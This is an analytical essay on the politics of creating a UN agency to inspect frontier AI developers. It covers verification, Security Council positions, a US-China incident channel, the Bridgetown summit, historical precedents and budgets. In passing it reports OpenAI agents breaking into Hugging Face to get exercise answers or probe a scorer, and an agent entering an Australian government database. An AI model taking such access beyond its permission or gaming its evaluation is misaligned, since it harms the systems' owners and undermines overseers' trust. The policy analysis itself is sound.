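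Defenders also argue that inspection need not be perfect. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states. If each yearly round of inspections has a 30% chance of finding a hidden project, the chance of finding it within three years is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Many governments would not take that risk if they expected to be punished when caught. However, a training run may last 100 days, so inspectors might get only one chance to find it. If they arrived late, the finished model would still exist.

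The defenders have the better case on large projects. An inspectorate could start by requiring every site above a certain number of chips to be declared, and check the declarations using a registry, power data and site visits. The critics are right about small projects and finished models, because nobody knows how to count them and enforcing a treaty that covered them would depend on informers and luck.

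The leading countries also may not accept the limits that inspectors would check. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

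## Whether states would create a UN agency

An agency that inspected frontier developers would do most of its work in the United States and China, and either government could refuse to let it in. Their consent is the hardest of four tests of whether a UN agency is politically feasible. The others are competence (having staff who can judge a frontier model), speed (opening before its rules are out of date) and money. How hard these tests are depends on what the agency is for. Other governments could set up an office to publish test methods without American or Chinese consent, but inspectors would need American permission to enter a data centre in California.

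### What the UN already has

The General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and write a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. Both deal only with civilian AI. The panel cannot demand a company's records, and the Dialogue cannot impose obligations.

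The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that it attracted more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. According to Guterres, 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. That is good evidence that the UN can bring in countries that other initiatives leave out.

The panel presented its preliminary report at the meeting. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the report gave evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Guterres also announced a child safety pledge, a fund for AI, a network to help countries build skills, and an initiative on environmental transparency at the meeting. None of these would involve testing frontier models or delaying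 their release.

The panel has also published shorter briefs, and one shows that it can work fairly fast. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a brief on the Hugging Face attack that came out as the General Assembly opened in September, about two months after the attack. But the panel assesses evidence that others have collected, and it would have had much less to assess if OpenAI had not let outside researchers read its transcripts.

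The next good opportunity to strengthen the two bodies is a review in 2027 or 2028. Tony Oweke, who helped secure their creation while advising Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the review could give them "more teeth", for example to work on norms. Member states can propose a new resolution at any time, but Oweke expects little material change in the short run. He also complained that AI companies call for international action but don't participate meaningfully when the UN discusses it.

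### What governments said at the Security Council

France held the Security Council presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial meeting on AI for the 23rd. According to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council had debated AI several times before and had held an informal dialogue on it three weeks earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026).

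The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, later explained the decision in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He cited that summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought it naive to assume that governments had heard about all of them. He also wrote that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their exercise, whereas METR had concluded in August that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The difference hardly affects the case for a meeting, but it shows how easily governments can act on different accounts of the same event. An agency that investigated incidents could give them a shared account.

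At the meeting, Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). France argued that the Council should discuss AI because it gives more people access to dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. France also has commercial ambitions in AI. A day earlier, Macron had told the General Assembly that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier models and that countries needed to be able to audit models themselves.

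The United States took the opposite position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. President Trump had told the General Assembly that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Kratsios had already rejected UN control of American AI policy before the Security Council in September 2025, according to Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

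Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with more say for developing countries, and hoped for an early global framework based on broad consensus. Fu also criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides. Earlier, in the summer, he had said that China would consult other countries on AI through the UN, according to China Daily (2026).

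China does support the idea, but its support has required little of it so far. Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, which would require less of China than letting foreign inspectors into its companies. A framework that needs broad consensus would also be hard to adopt if China opposed it. Russia's deputy ambassador said more directly that states should decide on controls at national level and that any dialogue should rest on consensus between governments.

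Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company leaders that preventing a disaster could not be left to them. He wants a single set of global standards, but plans to pursue them through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Only two of the Security Council's five permanent members, France and China, spoke in favor of making the rules at the UN.

That week, smaller states asked for influence and access as well as safety. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. Pakistan supported slower development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". President Lula of Brazil complained that a few technology companies were bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*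 (Dunya News, 2026) reports that developing countries in general demanded a greater role in shaping the rules.

These governments could easily supply the votes for a General Assembly resolution. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the general debate, up from five speeches four years earlier. But many of these governments want computing power and training at least as much as they want inspections, and a fund would give them more of what they asked for than an inspectorate would.

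The Council also heard from four outside experts, and their requests had a lot in common. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the details:

- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the scientific panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for sharing urgent threats.
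- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share the full traces of their agents' actions. This would turn part of the audit trail into an international record.

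All four asked for some form of incident reporting, testing or shared records, and the American government has no obvious reason to refuse all of these. But it objects to an institution with authority over American companies. The company leaders cannot consent on the government's behalf, even if their testimony is alarming.

### China's own organisation

While the UN held talks, China founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Fu described it to the Council as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. China proposed it in July 2025, so it went from proposal to functioning legal body in at most 14 months.

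Membership is open, and Fu invited more countries to join. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, has backed the Chinese initiative and welcomed the UN Dialogue, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). Other developing countries may well support both, since they can accept Chinese technology and training and keep their seats at the UN. The United States is very unlikely to join a body based in Shanghai while it rejects new global structures of any kind.

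The organisation makes a UN agency slightly less likely. China now has a place to set standards and share technology on terms it can influence, so it has less need for a new body in Geneva or New York. Fu's two positions are also hard to reconcile, because China wants the UN to be the main channel but has just created another one. Still, the organisation could become a partner of a UN agency, as regional development banks are partners of the World Bank. It would be a good early sign if the organisation used the same incident definitions and test methods as other countries.

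### The channel between the United States and China

Two days after Kratsios warned the Council about global governance, the White House announced an agreement on AI with China. Trump and Xi Jinping had just met in Washington for three days. The countries will hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and open a channel for communicating about serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

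The agreement left the most important details open. Berkowitz points out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose a Chinese company loses control of an agent that then enters an American hospital's network. The channel would be useful if Chinese officials had to call within hours and name the model, but nearly useless if they could first spend a week deciding whether the event was serious enough. The White House promised another meeting of the dialogue by November. Settling these details is the obvious task for that meeting, and would be a better measure of progress than the meeting itself.

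The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but that analysts valued the working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

The next table compares what the two governments have accepted with what different kinds of agency would need from them.

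| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | Accepts a channel with China | Accepts a channel with the United States |
| Common test methods | Its institute takes part in the international measurement network | Wants countries to coordinate standards, but is outside the network |
| Sharing benefits | Offers American technology to allies and partners | Offers cooperation through the UN and its own organisation |
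| A UN body with power over developers | Rejects it | Supports a UN framework, but has not offered inspections |

An agreement between the two powers could either replace a UN body or lead to one, and the Cold War offers examples of both. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests with Britain that August, and in 1967 they presented identical drafts of what became the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For both treaties, the two rivals settled the difficult points between themselves before many other countries joined. But their treaties on long-range missiles remained bilateral for decades.

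For AI, a channel between the United States and China cannot replace a wider warning system. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. A call from Washington to Beijing would not have helped Australia. The two powers could, however, do most of an inspectorate's work themselves. If they ever let in each other's inspectors, they might see little reason to share the findings with 190 other governments.

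The wording of any further agreement would be an early sign of whether a UN agency is becoming more likely. If the United States and China publish their definition of an incident, other countries can adopt it and ask to join the channel. If they keep it secret, a UN body would have to write its own.

### The Bridgetown summit

The UN and Barbados held their Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked member states to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica (2026) reports that the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries would also get support to implement it.

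Guterres did not call for a new agency or specify who would provide the oversight. An existing organisation, a network of national institutes or a new body could do it. Leaving this open may help, because governments can join the talks without first accepting an inspectorate. It also postpones a decision on who should do the job, which divides the Council's members.

Mia Mottley, the host, spoke for states that buy AI but have little part in making the rules for it. She wanted a "kill switch" for foreign models, and she wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes a proposal for governments, businesses and philanthropies to work together to provide regional pools of specialised chips, which would give countries a basic level of computing power.

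The summit's main document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of developing countries. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Nothing in the reported outcome obliges a government or a company to let outsiders test a model. The summit gave the UN a subject for negotiation and a deadline of November 2027, but the governments whose agreement matters most made no commitment.

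Opinions at the summit also differed on how fast AI should spread. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, thought that safety work was lagging behind AI in some respects, but also that the technology needed to spread faster in developing countries. Many governments in those countries would agree with both points, and an agency that only restricted AI would lose much of their support.

### A new Secretary-General and a new Congress

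Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. AFP reported on 24 November that the UN had not yet chosen one. Guterres intends to advise his successor that humanity must control AI to stay in control of its world, but the successor may have other priorities.

Hickok and colleagues argue that the choice of the next Secretary-General is critical for AI because so much of the UN's work on it came from Guterres. Their organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposed an international panel in 2023 and naturally wants its work to continue. They are right that a Secretary-General can appoint experts, convene summits and keep a subject on the agenda, but only member states can create an agency. The Secretary-General's appointment also needs a recommendation from the Security Council, where each permanent member has a veto. A candidate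 who campaigned for strong UN powers over AI would run a serious risk of an American veto.

American domestic policy on AI may change before American foreign policy does. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They could hold hearings, increase funding for AI testing and try to pass a domestic law on frontier models. A federal regulator with a right to see companies' records would make it much easier for the United States to take part in an international system later, because the regulator would have evidence to share.

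Congress cannot make a president negotiate a treaty or accept UN inspectors. A treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote, so it would need support from both parties. Unless Trump changes his position, US policy on a UN agency could not change until the next president takes office in January 2029, and that president might agree with Trump.

### How earlier agencies won consent

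Past agencies give some idea of how long it takes to turn a proposal into a working organisation. The table shows the time from the first detailed proposal that led to each body.

| Body | Proposal | Start of work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | April 1984, when the United States presented a draft treaty | April 1997 | 13 years |
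| UN scientific panel on AI | September 2024 | July 2026, with its first report | 1 year 10 months |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2025 | By September 2026 | At most 1 year 2 months |

The two AI bodies were much faster, mainly because they ask so little of their members. No country had to admit inspectors or destroy weapons. Talks on chemical weapons had begun well before 1984, and counting from their start instead would make the OPCW look even slower.

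The great powers' first attempt to agree on a nuclear energy agency failed. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work and punish violations, with no country able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. By the time Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to protect.

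Eisenhower's plan was also much more modest. It offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and did not require the great powers to give up their weapons. The Soviet Union was reluctant at first but joined the negotiations. Both superpowers wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and the IAEA would mainly inspect countries that did not have it.

The IAEA is a weak precedent for an AI agency because the superpowers accepted inspectors who would mostly visit other countries. Inspectors of frontier AI would mostly have to visit American and Chinese companies, so the great powers would have to concede much more than they did to the early IAEA.

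The OPCW is a closer comparison, because the United States and the Soviet Union both had large stocks of chemical weapons and agreed to let inspectors verify that they were destroyed. Several things made this possible. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the principle of compulsory inspections at short notice. Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s showed that such weapons were spreading. In 1990 the two countries agreed between themselves to stop producing chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks. Both also had nuclear and conventional weapons, which made chemical ones much less important.

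Trade also played a part. The chemical weapons treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, and American manufacturers feared losing sales if the United States stayed out. They urged the Senate to approve the treaty, which it did by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect. Market pressure of the kind Trager and colleagues propose for AI can therefore influence even the most powerful country if its own companies would lose money.

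The comparison with chemical weapons fails because the superpowers had little use for those weapons by 1990, whereas both Trump and Xi regard AI as central to their countries' economic and military strength. They would find it easier to limit something neither wants, such as AI that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, so Amodei's proposal to begin with narrow agreements has the best chance.

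### Time, staff and money

If a new American president proposed an agency in January 2029 and it took as long to set up as the IAEA did, it would open in August 2032. Anthropic alone had new internal models in August, September and November of this year, so any list of dangerous capabilities that negotiators wrote into a treaty in 2029 would probably be out of date long before inspectors could use it. The treaty would have to leave such details to technical staff, who could revise them within weeks, but states that distrust the agency will be reluctant to give its staff that freedom.

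A provisional body could save time, as one did in aviation. While states negotiated a treaty, the General Assembly could ask the scientific panel to keep a public list of AI incidents, or it could set up a small technical office. The review of the panel in 2027 or 2028 and Guterres's deadline of November 2027 are close enough for governments to discuss both at once. A resolution would not need American or Chinese consent, but without it the office would depend on what companies chose to tell it.

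Such an office could be competent without employing every expert itself. The IAEA relies partly on member states' laboratories to analyse environmental samples, and an AI agency could use national testing institutes in the same way. But only a few countries have the expertise, and an American or British institute may not be free to share what it finds about a model that its own government uses. The agency would need enough specialists of its own to notice when a test was weak.

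The UN would struggle to hire them. AI companies pay far more, and the UN has been cutting posts because member states, above all the United States, pay late or withhold money. The UN's regular budget for 2026 is about $3.45 billion, of which the United States is supposed to pay 22% and China about 20%.

A small agency would not cost much by comparison. Suppose it had 300 staff at an average cost of $300,000 each, plus $60 million a year for computing and security:

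300 × $300,000 + $60 million = $150 million

That is about 4% of the UN's regular budget. If members divided it on the same scale, the United States would pay $33 million and China about $30 million. If the United States paid nothing, the other members would each have to pay 28% more (1 ÷ 0.78 = 1.28), bringing China's share to roughly $38 million. They could afford this, but they might be less happy with China as the agency's largest contributor.

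An inspectorate would cost more. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year, and is still short of money. The computing pools that participants discussed in Bridgetown could cost even more. A pool of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, excluding buildings and electricity, which is twice the small agency's yearly budget. The parts of an agency that poorer countries want most would therefore depend most on rich donors.

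Donors can also leave. The United States, for many years the largest contributor to the World Health Organization (WHO), withdrew in January 2026. The WHO had to cut staff and programmes, even though it was almost 80 years old and nearly every country belonged to it. An AI agency could protect itself a little by building up a reserve and charging developers fees, as some national regulators do. But fees from a handful of companies would give those companies influence over the agency, and it could collect the fees only in countries whose laws required payment.

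A serious accident could change the politics faster than a summit, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power. The attack on Hugging Face brought the company leaders before the Security Council and may have helped the United States and China agree on a channel, but it did not persuade the American government to accept a UN agency. If a worse incident does, states will be able to act much sooner with a small office already in place that has trained staff, agreed definitions and a list of contacts.
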